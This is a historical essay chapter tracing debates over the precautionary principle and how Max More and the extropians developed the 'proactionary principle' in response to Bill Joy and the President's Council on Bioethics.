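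Bostrom's answer was the most detailed and the most alarming. He imagined that a leading laboratory had built an assembler, a machine that can make almost any structure atom by atom, and that others would soon copy it. He wanted states to restrict everyone's use of assemblers, with thorough monitoring, until a reliable defence existed. If a country refused, they should first try to persuade it. If that failed, a powerful country or coalition should threaten force and then use it, even if the country had attacked nobody. He argued that developing the technology without controls was an act of aggression because it endangered everyone. He added that the attackers should use no more force than necessary and might owe compensation to the other country's people.

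He at least explained what to do when talks fail, which More did not. But his plan conflicts with his own argument against bans. If one breach can destroy the world, temporary controls must prevent every breach while they last, just as a permanent ban must. His best reply is that it is easier to keep a secret for a few years than forever, but this is true only if the defence arrives in a few years.

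Force also requires good information. Bostrom published the paper a year before the invasion of Iraq, which the American government justified partly by pointing to mobile germ laboratories that turned out not to exist. Hughes cites these laboratories to show how small a dangerous facility could be, but the mistake is also a reason for caution about pre-emptive war. Replicators would be at least as hard to find, and a government that expected an attack might release its own first.

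Surveillance would make such mistakes less likely, and Bostrom recommended developing it vigorously. But he listed a repressive world government among the existential disasters, and noted that advanced surveillance might make such a government permanent. This worry resembles the extropians' fear of central control. Hughes relied on democratic institutions to keep the inspectors honest, and Bostrom hoped for the same when he called for strengthening the traditions that help democracies prosper.

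### Shifting positions

Few people stayed entirely in one camp. Bostrom founded the WTA and, in 2004, co-founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies with Hughes, who became its executive director. Cascio became a fellow there. Bostrom presented an early version of *Existential Risks* at a Foresight gathering in April 2001, and he thanked Freitas and Joy for their help with it.

Hughes later wrote a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited. According to the abstract in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), he argued that utopian and apocalyptic thinking both lead people to misjudge such risks and can make them fatalistic. By then he was criticising doomsayers as well as the extropians.

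In October 2005 Kurzweil and Joy published an article in the *New York Times* condemning the release of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. They called the genome a recipe for a weapon and asked for international agreements to limit such publications. Kurzweil had not accepted a ban on genetic engineering, but he now agreed with Joy that scientists should keep some knowledge from the public.

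## What did the precautionary principle say between 1992 and 2000?

Cascio and More both offered alternatives to the precautionary principle, but governments and campaigners had written so many versions of it that a critic had to choose which to attack. More recognized this in *The Proactionary Principle*, where he separated a weak form, which covers only threats of serious or irreversible harm, from a strong form, which also covers lesser harms. He then made six objections to the principle as a whole and concluded that every version was biased against progress. That conclusion was too hasty, because an extropian could accept some versions without much discomfort.

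Max More traced the idea to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of foresight, which West German governments used from the 1970s to justify acting early against pollution. The UN General Assembly adopted the *World Charter for Nature* (UN General Assembly, 1982) by 111 votes to 1, and the European Commission later called the charter the first international recognition of the principle.

### Uncertainty is no excuse

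In June 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro agreed on the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (United Nations, 1992). Under its Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." to justify postponing cost-effective action against environmental degradation. States are to apply this approach "according to their capabilities", so poor countries may do less.

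Principle 15 rules out a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for inaction, but not other excuses. For example, a minister would violate it by delaying a ban on a pesticide only because nobody was certain that it was wiping out a species of fish, but could still delay because the ban would cost more than it was worth. The principle also does not assign the burden of proof. The declaration was not a treaty and was not legally binding, but its wording spread. Canada put Rio's definition into its environmental protection act, according to committee testimony on openparliament.ca.

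The United Nations completed its climate convention on 9 May 1992, a month before the Rio summit, and the convention took effect in March 1994. Article 3, in the *Full Text of the Convention* (UNFCCC), goes slightly further than the Rio Declaration because governments "should take precautionary measures", not merely stop using uncertainty as an excuse. But it uses "should" where the Declaration uses "shall", and it calls for policies that bring global benefits "at the lowest possible cost". Although the convention is binding, it obliges governments only to be guided by this article.

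### A duty to act at sea

In September 1992, countries bordering the North-East Atlantic accepted a much stronger version of the principle in the OSPAR treaty, named after the Oslo and Paris treaties it replaced. Ministers from the North Sea states had already promised in 1990 to act against persistent poisons even without scientific evidence that discharges caused damage.

Under the *Convention Text* (OSPAR, 1992), members "shall apply" the precautionary principle. Even without conclusive evidence of cause and effect, they must take preventive measures when they have "reasonable grounds for concern" that something people put into the sea may endanger health, harm marine life, damage amenities or interfere with other legitimate uses.

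The OSPAR treaty does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible. A fouled beach would be enough, so the treaty counts as strong precaution by More's test. It has been binding since 25 March 1998, so More was right that treaties had gone beyond the mild version agreed at Rio. But members need reasonable grounds for concern, so a bare possibility of harm is not enough, and no company has to prove that its discharges are harmless. Members also vote on the detailed measures, and a government that cannot accept a decision has 200 days to opt out. The treaty originally applied the principle only to pollution by substances and energy, but members later extended it to all human activities, according to OSPAR's *Precautionary Principle*.

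### Wingspread and the burden of proof

More's main target was the Wingspread Statement, which he dated to 1999. It came from a meeting in Racine, Wisconsin, which IATP's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) dates to 23–25 January 1998. More may have been thinking of a book that two of the participants edited in 1999. The participants had no power to make law. According to the organisers' announcement, the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), there were 32 of them, including scientists, lawyers, campaigners, a farmer, a trade unionist and a Massachusetts legislator.

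The 1998 Wingspread Statement called for precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Max More left out the word "fully". This small slip makes the statement sound more like a rule for acting without evidence, when it was about acting on incomplete evidence.

The participants also wanted the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public", to bear the burden of proof. They did not specify whether the proponent had to prove that the activity was reasonably safe, safer than the alternatives, or completely harmless. A new medicine might meet the first two standards but never the third. In their announcement, the organisers chose the strictest reading, under which those responsible for an activity must "vouch for its harmlessness".

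The participants wanted to shift the burden of proof because existing methods, such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, gave new products the benefit of the doubt. If a product later hurt people, the victims had to prove what had caused their injuries.

Asbestos is the classic example of this problem. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain introduced dust controls in parts of the industry in 1931, and the epidemiologist Richard Doll linked heavy exposure to lung cancer in 1955, but the government did not ban white asbestos, the most widely used type, until 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears thirty years or more after exposure, so a government that waits for deaths before acting will already have let a generation of workers breathe the dust. Mesothelioma was still killing about 2,500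 people a year in Britain in the 2010s.

Asbestos is a powerful argument for weak precaution. By 1931 the British government had good evidence that it caused serious and irreversible lung disease, which under Rio's rule would have justified much tighter limits. The argument for reversing the burden of proof is less clear. Defenders of Wingspread could fairly point out that manufacturers spent decades disputing the evidence, and would have had less to gain from doubt if they had needed to prove safety themselves. But the warnings about asbestos came true, and a fair test of the strong rule would also include false alarms and the useful products people would have lost because of them.

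### Permission to refuse modified organisms

On 29 January 2000, governments adopted the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000), a treaty on trade in living genetically engineered organisms. It took effect on 11 September 2003, according to the law firm Schiff Hardin (2021).

Under the protocol, a lack of scientific certainty "shall not prevent" a country from restricting an import to avoid possible harm to biological diversity. The country may also consider risks to human health. The harm need not be serious, but the protocol does not require any country to refuse an import. A government could reject seed for Golden Rice without proof that it was dangerous, or accept it, and comply with the protocol either way.

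The protocol has no general rule on the burden of proof, but its procedure usually works against the exporter when evidence is missing. An exporter must give notice before first shipping an organism meant for release into the environment, and the importing country has 270 days to decide. Its silence does not count as consent. It may also require the exporter to carry out and pay for a risk assessment.

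Exporters have some protection. They can ask for a review when new evidence appears, and the importing country must reply within 90 days and explain its decision. The protocol also exempts medicines for humans if other international agreements or organisations deal with them. The treaty had much more to do with seeds and crops than with medicine, although More described the precautionary principle as a favourite tool of people who opposed medical biotechnology.

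### The European Commission's conditions

Four days later the European Commission issued its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (European Commission, 2000). The European Community's treaty already required environmental policy to be based on the principle, but did not define it. The Commission wanted to explain how it would use the principle and to stop governments from using it as disguised protectionism.

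The European Commission also wanted to restore confidence after what it called "recent events" in a press release. The most notorious was mad cow disease, or BSE. British ministers had assured the public that beef was safe, but in March 1996 they announced that the disease had probably spread to people. The European Community banned exports of British beef, and in 1998 the European Court of Justice upheld the ban, ruling that the authorities could act before the reality and seriousness of a health risk were fully apparent.

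The Commission set out conditions for using the principle. Officials must first identify a possible danger and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. If the evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain, they decide whether to act, and doing nothing may be the right answer. Any measure they choose must be:

- proportionate to the level of protection they want, without aiming at zero risk
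- free of arbitrary discrimination and consistent with measures in similar cases
- based on the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting
- open to review as scientists learn more.

Several of these conditions resemble what More proposed four years later as an alternative to precaution. The first draft of his principle asked decision-makers to rely on science, keep restrictions proportionate and count the opportunities lost, but did not mention that the Commission already required something similar. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, did notice the importance of costs. It urged the Commission a week before publication not to hold back the principle for financial reasons, according to Agence Europe's *In a memorandum, the EEB sets out its concept of "precautionary principle"* (2000).

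The Commission was more willing to restrict technology than More was. It gave public health more weight than economic considerations and treated the acceptable level of risk as a political choice. It also told officials to consider the views of credible scientists even if they were in a minority. Under these rules, a government could restrict a product that most experts considered safe.

The Commission took a middle position on the burden of proof. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, European consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions, because companies need approval before they can sell them. Officials may shift the burden to the producer in other cases, but the Commission wrote that this "cannot be made a general rule".

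The review condition is weaker than it looks because it has no deadline. A restriction can last as long as the science remains inconclusive and the authorities consider the risk too high. If the restriction stops the research, the science may never become conclusive. The Commission recognised this and wanted research to continue. Joy's relinquishment would fail that condition because he wanted to limit the pursuit of the knowledge.

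The Communication was guidance and did not change the law. The Commission overstated the legal status of precaution when it claimed that it had become "a full-fledged and general principle of international law". In 1998 the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had declined to decide whether precaution had that status when they ruled against Europe's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle. Europe lost because it had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. WTO rules on food safety allow temporary restrictions when evidence is insufficient, but a government must look for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

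### Which versions were strong?

| Text | Harm that triggers action | Evidence needed | Action permitted or required | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full certainty, with no stated minimum | Uncertainty cannot excuse delay, but other reasons can | Not assigned |
| Climate convention (UNFCCC), 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty, with no stated minimum | Governments "should" act, cost-effectively | Not assigned |
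| OSPAR, 1992 | Hazards to health, marine life, amenities or other uses of the sea | Reasonable grounds for concern | Required | Not assigned |
| Wingspread (Science and Environmental Health Network), 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causal links may be unproven | Recommended for everyone | On the proponent |
| Cartagena Protocol (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity), 2000 | Possible harm to biological diversity, taking health into account | Less than certainty about the extent of harm | Permitted | No general rule, but exporters may have to assess the risk |
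| European Commission, 2000 | Possible danger to health or the environment | A scientific evaluation that gives grounds for concern | Permitted, within conditions | Case by case, and on producers where products need approval |

Under More's division, the Rio Declaration and the climate convention are weak versions of the principle. OSPAR is strong because members must act even on minor harms, and Wingspread is strong because it also puts the burden of proof on the innovator. The Cartagena Protocol does not fit the division. More would have to call it strong because it omits the condition of serious or irreversible harm, yet a country can admit every modified crop and still comply. The Commission's version is also mixed, since it sets a low threshold for considering action but places several limits on what officials may then do. None of the six legally required innovators in general to prove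 that their work was safe.

The dangers Joy described would trigger even the weakest version of the precautionary principle. Replicators that consumed the living world would cause serious and irreversible damage, so under Rio's rule a government could not use doubts about whether such machines were possible as a reason for doing nothing. But the rule calls only for cost-effective measures, so Joy would still have to show that relinquishment was one, and More denied that it was.

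### Where did the strictest version come from?

More also quoted an "alternative formulation", under which nobody may develop a new technology or start a new productive activity "unless we can scientifically prove that no harm to health or environment will result". He gave no source, the sentence is not in any of the six texts, and its author remains unknown.

Ronald Bailey reported a similar rule from a meeting of technology's critics in New York in February 2001. In Reason's *Rebels Against the Future*, he paraphrased the activist Stephanie Mills as wanting proof of "no negative impact" before anyone could use a new development in science or technology. He quoted her as saying that new chemicals and technologies should be "presumed guilty until proven innocent", which is less definite about the standard of proof. Bailey was a keynote speaker at the 2004 summit from which More's principle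 came, so More may have picked up the idea from him, but this is a guess.

Bailey had better evidence that some campaigners wanted an impossible standard. In *Rage Against the Machines*, his longer account for Reason, someone asked how a scientist could prove a modified crop safe without the field trials the principle would forbid. Martin Teitel, who directed the Council for Responsible Genetics, replied that it was politically safer to ask for safety than to admit he wanted to shut the science down. If biotechnologists had to prove a negative, he said, "they don't get to do it period". Bailey was a hostile reporter, but he presents this last remark as a direct quotation.

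The official wording closest to More's version is in the World Charter for Nature. The UN General Assembly resolved that where possible adverse effects "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Taken alone, this is almost as strict as More's version, because people rarely fully understand the effects of anything new. But it applied only to activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature. Their proponents also had to show that the expected benefits outweighed the potential damage, which would make no sense if the Assembly had meant to forbid all harm. The Charter was a resolution, not a treaty, so the United States, which cast the only vote against it, had no obligation to follow it.

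No treaty or general law on technology appears to have contained More's version. Laws on particular products come closer. A 1996 American law lets regulators allow pesticide residues in food only if they find "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". This resembles More's version, but reasonable certainty is less than scientific proof, and the law does not stop a company from developing and testing a new pesticide. The Commission described European approval rules as treating some products as dangerous until businesses have done the scientific work to show they are safe. More's version would forbid developing a product as well as selling it, so nobody could make the product to test it.

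## How did the quarrel with Joy become a principle?

When Ronald Bailey spoke about the precautionary principle at the extropians' fifth conference, in June 2001, he asked the 150 or so participants whether they had heard of it. Fewer than ten raised a hand, according to his account for Reason. Less than three years later, Extropy Institute was promising an answer to the principle.

Joy was a far more familiar opponent. Kurzweil told the conference that he had opened one of their public debates by reading a fake press release in which Sun Microsystems promised to stop making faster computers because they would lead to the destruction of the human race. But Joy was no longer the only target. Extropy Institute's events page, *Conferences & Summits*, listed him with Prince Charles, who had complained that genetic engineers of food were entering realms that belonged to God, and Daniel Callahan,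 whom it quoted as wanting to make longevity research "socially despicable".

A good answer to Joy would not have addressed Callahan's objection, because Joy feared weapons that anyone could make, whereas Callahan doubted that much longer lives were worth pursuing. The precautionary principle was a more convenient target because campaigners could invoke it against a crop, a pesticide or a gene therapy, whatever their deeper reason for opposing it. It was also already in treaties, while no government had taken up relinquishment.

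### A teach-in in New York

In February 2001, four months before the conference, Bailey had watched campaigners promote the principle at a two-day teach-in on technology at Hunter College in New York. The International Forum on Globalization, a network of free-trade critics, held the teach-in, and the organisers counted about 1,400 registrants. Jerry Mander, who ran it, wanted to unite technology's critics with the protest movement that had formed at the World Trade Organization's 1999 meeting in Seattle.

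Bailey's report for Reason mostly lists demands. The campaigner Jeremy Rifkin wanted a strict worldwide moratorium on releasing modified organisms, an end to patents on genes, and a global tax on gene therapies and biotech drugs, with the proceeds going to developing countries. Rich Hayes, who ran a group concerned with human genetics, wanted immediate global bans on reproductive cloning and on genetic changes that children would inherit. Pat Mooney, a Canadian activist, repeated the White House's promises that nanotechnology could end hunger and cure disease, and called them scary.

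Bailey was not neutral. Hayes had warned the audience about a movement celebrating a "techno-eugenic posthuman future" and named Bailey's magazine as one of the movement's leaders. Bailey ended his report by declaring that the struggle for the future had begun.

His case against precaution relied on two speakers, Stephanie Mills and Martin Teitel. Teitel's admission that the precautionary principle would let him stop biotechnology without saying so was damaging, but it shows only how one activist hoped to use the principle. Rifkin and Hayes openly asked for bans and moratoria, and did not need the principle to do so.

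Bailey had a better reason to connect precaution with medicine, because at least one prominent opponent of human genetic engineering had invoked the precautionary principle. In Reason's *Making the Future Safe*, Bailey described George Annas, an American health lawyer who wanted to apply the principle to technological innovation and had drafted a model treaty against reproductive cloning and inheritable genetic changes.

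Angelica reported that Bailey quoted the Wingspread wording at the extropians' conference, including the word "fully", which More later left out. Bailey also described an alliance between environmental activists and religious opponents of abortion, which worried him more than the teach-in did. Both groups were supporting a bill in Congress against human cloning, which he expected to block stem cell research as well. The extropians now had opponents on the left and the right who might pass a law together, and neither group was much concerned with self-copying machines.

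### Was it a battle?

In his banquet address in San José, Greg Burch argued from history that some conflicts over basic values cannot be avoided, and set out three strategies for dealing with opponents. Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic, thought the address excellent but "far too structured by the rhetoric of conflict and even battle". He allowed that this language might turn out to be literally true, and in places already was, but he thought choosing it would be self-defeating.

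Burch (2001), in *Evolution or Revolution?*, replied on the email list at the end of June and conceded a good deal. He wrote that most people were probably not polarised about progress, so the best short-term strategy was to appeal to the middle ground. He cited the nineteenth century, when Western societies stayed religious and still adopted new science fairly peacefully. But he also cited the American and French revolutions and China's long upheaval after contact with the West, where he thought nobody could have reconciled the old values with the new ones. He did not know whether his own period was more like the nineteenth-century West or these upheavals.

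His examples don't really answer Broderick. Even if a serious conflict was coming, a small movement would need undecided people on its side, and talk of battle was a poor way to win them over. A rule about weighing the costs of regulation was more likely to persuade them, because someone who wanted cheaper medicines could accept it without wanting to live for ever.

Natasha Vita-More was closer to Broderick, at least in public. She told Angelica that her new campaign group, the Progress Action Coalition, or Pro-Act, did not want to "point a harsh finger" at anyone. She thought worries about corporate control, modified food and toxic chemicals were partly valid, though she said opponents based them more on ideology and fear than on knowledge. Before the conference she had talked to leading people at Greenpeace, the Green Party and Rifkin's foundation. She was blunter with the extropians themselves.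 In *Progresss Action Coalition (Pro-Act)*, an announcement sent to the email list ten days after the conference, Vita-More (2001) wrote of people "who pound their fists on the table and want to halt progress".

### What became of Pro-Act?

Vita-More directed Pro-Act, which was meant to counter Greenpeace. More, Burch, the security consultant Harvey Newstrom and E. Shaun Russell helped her start it, and they had secured a website in April 2001. She described Pro-Act as an independent organisation that would build networks among people optimistic about technology. Its first project was a moderated email forum for sharing information.

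Pro-Act seems to have faded within a few years. Vita-More had founded it to run campaigns like the 2004 summit against the precautionary principle, but Extropy Institute organised that summit instead. When Extropy Institute's board listed the movement's achievements in 2006, it included the magazine, the conferences, the email lists and the summit, but not Pro-Act. The omission is weak evidence because Pro-Act was formally separate, but the two organisations had shared their leaders, who would have had little reason to leave out a success.

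### What did Bush's council object to?

*Beyond Therapy*, which the President's Council on Bioethics published in October 2003, prompted the summit. In it, Leon Kass and his colleagues asked what would happen if people used medicine for purposes other than healing, such as choosing their children's traits, improving performance in sport, slowing ageing, or dulling painful memories.

The council discussed whether these uses would be safe and fair, but was more interested in objections that would remain even if they were. Parents who chose a child's traits might find it harder to accept the child as a gift. An athlete who owed a record to a drug could take less credit for it. A person who blunted the memory of something shameful might lose part of the truth about his own life, and people who expected to live much longer might feel less urgency to use the time. The council offered these as reasons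 for reflection and proposed no new laws.

In his January review *Tolstoy and the Beltway*, Easterbrook (2004) remarked that it was unusual for a presidential commission to write about the soul, or to suggest that people would experience life more fully if they knew they had to die. Joy had doubted whether near-immortality was worth the risk of extinction, but the council doubted whether it was desirable at all. The council was therefore attacking the central hope of many extropians, who regarded death as the main problem technology should solve.

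This was not an argument from precaution, because someone who knew exactly what a drug did, and that it was safe, could still think it would spoil an achievement. The summit therefore had two targets, a rule about uncertain harm and an argument about how to live, which called for different answers.

The extropians had a more immediate quarrel with the council over stem cells. In the last days of the summit, the White House replaced two members who had spoken favourably about cloning embryos for research. One was Elizabeth Blackburn, a biologist who later shared a Nobel Prize. The White House said that their terms had expired in January. According to Fight Aging!'s *Bioethics Council* (2004), Blackburn thought that Bush was "stacking the council with the compliant". The blog asked readers to demand the council's abolition, but James Hughes thought the council was largely irrelevant. He had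 just come back from a technology meeting where a Commerce Department official warned against Luddism.

### How was the summit meant to work?

The Vital Progress Summit was held entirely online from 15 to 29 February 2004. Vita-More (2004) explained the plan to the email list on 7 February in *Nominate/Suggest Catalysts for VP Summit!*, when she was still looking for participants.

1. Keynote participants would write statements, which the Institute would post on the first day.
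2. Ordinary participants would discuss the statements in an online "Workshop" open to everyone attending.
3. About thirty invited people and organisations, called "catalysts", would provoke the discussion and pass the best ideas back to the keynote authors, who could revise their statements.
4. The catalysts would also have a separate "Production Room", where they would combine the statements, their own thoughts and the useful parts of the discussion into a final product.

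On this plan, the catalysts would write the result together. Vita-More nominated the first candidate herself, a regular on the list called Spike.

The Institute announced thirteen keynote participants. Besides More, Vita-More, Kurzweil, Bailey and Christine Peterson, they included three people who worked on ageing: Aubrey de Grey, the pathologist Roy Walford and Michael West, who ran a company that cloned embryos to obtain stem cells. The others were Robert Freitas, the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky, the molecular biologist Lee Silver, the law professor Michael Shapiro and Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at the University of California, Los Angeles. When More later credited the contributors, he named only ten as keynote participants and thanked Minsky, Silver and West for their support, so those three probably never wrote statements.

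The Institute called the event a discussion and debate, but nobody on the list defended *Beyond Therapy* or the precautionary principle. Participants could discuss how to answer their opponents, but they were unlikely to hear a keynote speaker side with those opponents.

They were to produce a concise response to the precautionary principle, a statement of policy and values to counter *Beyond Therapy*, and a collection of links to sympathetic organisations and journalists. Course materials for schools and colleges would follow. The Institute later scheduled a second summit for the winter of 2005, but it probably never took place, because the board mentioned only the first when it closed the organisation.

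### Kurzweil was still answering Joy

In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, Kurzweil (2004) was supposed to respond to the bioethics council, but he mentioned neither its report nor the precautionary principle in his argument. He wrote about relinquishment instead, and repeated much of his 2000 reply to Joy.

A new opponent, the environmental writer Bill McKibben, called for a stop to further progress in such technologies in his book *Enough* (2003). He compared technology to beer, saying that one or two are good but eight are a mistake. Kurzweil replied that this ignored the suffering that technology could still relieve. That is a fair answer if the next technology is a cure, but it does not show that people can have the cure without the dangers, and Kurzweil himself thought the two were inseparable.

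He was fairly frank about those dangers, writing that college laboratories could already make the kind of pathogen he had warned about in 2000 and that hostile artificial intelligence would be the most daunting threat. He expected people to fight runaway replicators, or "gray goo", with "blue goo", nanomachines that would act as police. He admitted that each protection would work only against attackers up to a certain level of sophistication and that nobody could promise to prevent all misuse, so he thought society's highest priority had to be keeping defences ahead of attacks.

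Kurzweil also cited Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a warning against giving up the pursuit of knowledge. Kass had used the same novel as a warning against biotechnology, because its citizens are engineered before birth and kept content with drugs. The novel partly supports Kurzweil's reading, since its rulers suppress science to keep society stable. But they have kept the technologies that Kass feared, so the book is awkward to cite against him.

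Kurzweil's statement shows that the summit directly continued the argument with Joy for at least one of its main participants. But it has little in common with the principle More published afterwards. Kurzweil wanted society to set a priority for research and build defences, whereas More offered a test for proposed restrictions.

### Who coined "proactionary"?

The word "proactionary" appeared in public before the summit began. On 14 February, Extropy Institute (2004) issued a press release announcing plans for the summit to deliver a "ProActionary Statement" against both *Beyond Therapy* and the use of the precautionary principle. At that point the word described a whole document, not yet a principle. In a second release, on 20 February, Extropy Institute (2004) again promised a response to precaution but did not use the word.

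None of these documents names the person who coined "proactionary." More had written of "proaction" in his *Principles of Extropy* the year before, and could easily have gone from there to a rhyme with "precautionary." Vita-More chaired the summit, and the capital A in "ProActionary" recalls the name of her coalition, Pro-Act. The media consultant named on the press release could also have coined it. More and Vita-More are the most likely candidates, but they were married and ran the Institute together, and may not have known which of them said it first.

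More later gave the discussion a larger role. In the public draft, he wrote that the principle "emerged out of a critical discussion" of precaution at the summit. In *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)*, he told the story in the first person plural: "We saw that the precautionary principle is riddled with fatal weaknesses." A blogger at Fight Aging! also wrote, in a May 2004 post called *The Proactionary Principle*, that the idea had come together during the summit.

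The press release does not contradict this, but it makes the process look less open. The organisers had decided before the first day that precaution needed an answer, and had already named that answer. The keynote authors had probably written their statements by then, since these were due online the next morning. The participants could still have supplied the arguments, but their discussion can only have shaped the answer's content.

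### What More wrote after the summit

More published the result as version 1.0 of *The Proactionary Principle*, a draft for public comment. He named himself as its author and said he had based it "in large part" on the keynote statements and the participants' discussions. Vita-More had planned for thirty catalysts to produce the text, and some of them may have helped, but More did not describe it as jointly written. The draft is undated, but a reader had commented on the Fight Aging! post about it by 16 May, so More finished it within eleven weeks of the summit's end.

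More's examples suggest that some of his material came from an older American argument about environmental and medical regulation. He wrote about pesticides, chlorine, modified crops, and Alar, a chemical that growers had sprayed on apples until a public scare in 1989. He also cited three people who took part in that argument: Elizabeth Whelan, who campaigned against what she saw as baseless health scares; the biochemist Bruce Ames, who had argued that people take in far larger amounts of dangerous chemicals from nature than from industry; and Sam Kazman, for the point that precaution acts like an injunction without a court. (More placed Ames at Los Angeles, but Ames worked at Berkeley.)

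Bailey is the most likely link between that argument and the extropians. In 2002 he edited a book attacking environmental "myths" for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the think tank where Kazman worked. But Max More could just as well have found these writers himself, since many libertarians read them.

More's draft does not mention Joy, replicators or superintelligent machines, which is the clearest sign of how far the target had moved in four years. The extropians had started by arguing about mistakes that might leave nobody to correct them, whereas a mistake about an apple spray can make people ill or ruin farmers but will leave someone to correct it. A rule that works well for apple sprays might be a poor guide to replicators, and the draft did not separate the two.

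Some of More's supporters treated his quarrel with Joy and his quarrel with the precautionary principle as one. In a shorter notice also called *The Proactionary Principle*, the blogger at Fight Aging! described relinquishment as "the path of the precautionary principle" and blamed it for millions of avoidable deaths. But Joy thought the dangers were already clear enough, and wanted people to stop before they had the knowledge to cause them. Because his case did not rest on scientific uncertainty, More could not answer it by refuting any version of the precautionary principle.

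The first reader to comment on the May post was Stephen Gordon, who wrote for another technology blog. He took up More's claim that the common law handles risk better than precaution does, and gave its best-known formula. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of preventing an accident, P its probability and L the loss if it happens. Gordon thought this provided only a framework for argument, because people would disagree about what to put into it.

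His example was embryonic stem cell research, where the probability doesn't help because the research is certain to destroy the embryo. Gordon retold a story about Michael West, who asked an opponent speaking for the Catholic position to choose between the death of a child who needed stem cells and the death of an embryo a few days old. The opponent chose the child's death, reasoning that life on earth matters little compared with eternity. West said he could not have been more horrified if he had witnessed a murder.

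The two men agreed about the facts, so a better way of estimating risks would not have narrowed their disagreement. The same was true of the extropians and much of *Beyond Therapy*. In his draft, More could tell a regulator to count the benefits of a drug that slowed ageing, but Kass's council had asked whether the extra years were a benefit. A separate statement of values was promised at the summit to answer that question, but the response to precaution is the part that lasted.

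Precaution was still obscure outside these circles. On 12 May 2004, a few days before Gordon's comment, Rifkin (2004) wrote in *The Guardian* that most people had probably never heard of it. In the article, *A precautionary tale*, he also called it the most radical idea about humanity's relationship to nature since the Enlightenment. Bailey had reached much the same two conclusions in San José three years earlier, but the idea alarmed him, while Rifkin welcomed it.

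More kept revising the text after the Institute collected its first comments. In November 2005 he posted an "almost-final" version of *The Proactionary Principle* to the extropians' list and asked for suggestions. He said it was now the centre of a book he was halfway through writing.

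## What does the proactionary principle tell a decision-maker to do?

The text that More called almost final in November 2005 went through at least two more versions. He seems never to have finished the book he was writing around it. In August 2010 he began posting parts of the manuscript online, and in the first post, *The Perils of Precaution* (2010), he said the principle would be chapter 4.

In every version of the principle, More kept the provisions on the burden of proof and the duty to account for the losses a restriction would cause, but he rewrote much of the rest.

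### How did the text change?

| | 2004 | July 2005 | November 2005 | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sub-principles | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 and a preamble |
| Burden of proof on those who want restrictions | First item | First item | First item | First item | In the preamble |
| Explicit forecasting methods | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Process open to people affected | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
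| Later review | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, in time to correct mistakes | Tracking, with no set trigger |
| Respect for differing values | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligent life before other species | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Human health before the environment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restitution for harm | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The opening statement in version 1.0 of *The Proactionary Principle* applied only when somebody proposed "restrictive measures", so a company with a new pesticide had nothing to do under it until someone proposed restricting the product. In version 1.2, dated 29 July 2005, More addressed everyone considering "whether and how to develop, deploy, or restrict new technologies". Nine days earlier, in a lecture at a nanotechnology workshop, he had said the principle was biased against neither innovation nor caution. He said people should ask not only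 whether to go ahead but also "which way should we go?"

The July version also covered method in much more detail. In 2004 More had told decision-makers to rely on available science and allow for common errors in reasoning. He now wanted them to publish their forecasting procedure, choose disinterested experts, appoint a devil's advocate and have a review panel check the work.

Some of the new material resembles the part of the Wingspread Statement that More had not quoted. The statement, as the Science and Environmental Health Network published it, ends by calling for an open process that includes "potentially affected parties" and for a study of all the alternatives, "including no action". More's July version has both phrases. He may have borrowed them, or both texts may have followed the usual language of environmental impact assessment, in which officials compare a project with doing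 nothing. The Wingspread participants also wanted the process to be democratic, a requirement More never added.

In the November draft of *The Proactionary Principle*, More told decision-makers to respect the different weights people give to shared values. His July lecture suggests why. In it, he said that poorer countries might reasonably accept some environmental damage in return for economic growth, as richer countries had done decades before.

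In earlier versions, More also ranked risks to "human and other intelligent life" above risks to other species. *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* drops this ranking without explanation. This made little practical difference, because the 2008 text still put human health before the environment "within reasonable limits", but by 2013 that priority was gone too. An environmental regulator would find the later versions easier to accept. They also look less transhumanist, since "other intelligent life" could have meant intelligent machines.

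For his chapter in the 2013 anthology by More and Vita-More, Max More cut his ten principles to five "Pro-Actions". He probably took the idea from Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, who had already reduced them to five Pro-Actions of his own. Kelly's list, in The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, included rapid restitution for harm and the use of everyday life as a source of "large scale experiments" on technology. Both ideas appear in More's chapter. More had stated a preference for compensation over prohibition since 2004, but only in his commentary on the principle.

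These changes suggest that More wanted not only an argument against regulation but also a procedure that officials and companies could use, including those with no interest in transhumanism. But he never made the procedure neutral. He kept the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions, and in 2013 he warned readers not to confuse a balanced view with "being middle-of-the-road". The burden matters mainly when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is for new technologies, because whoever bears it then loses.

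### The ten questions

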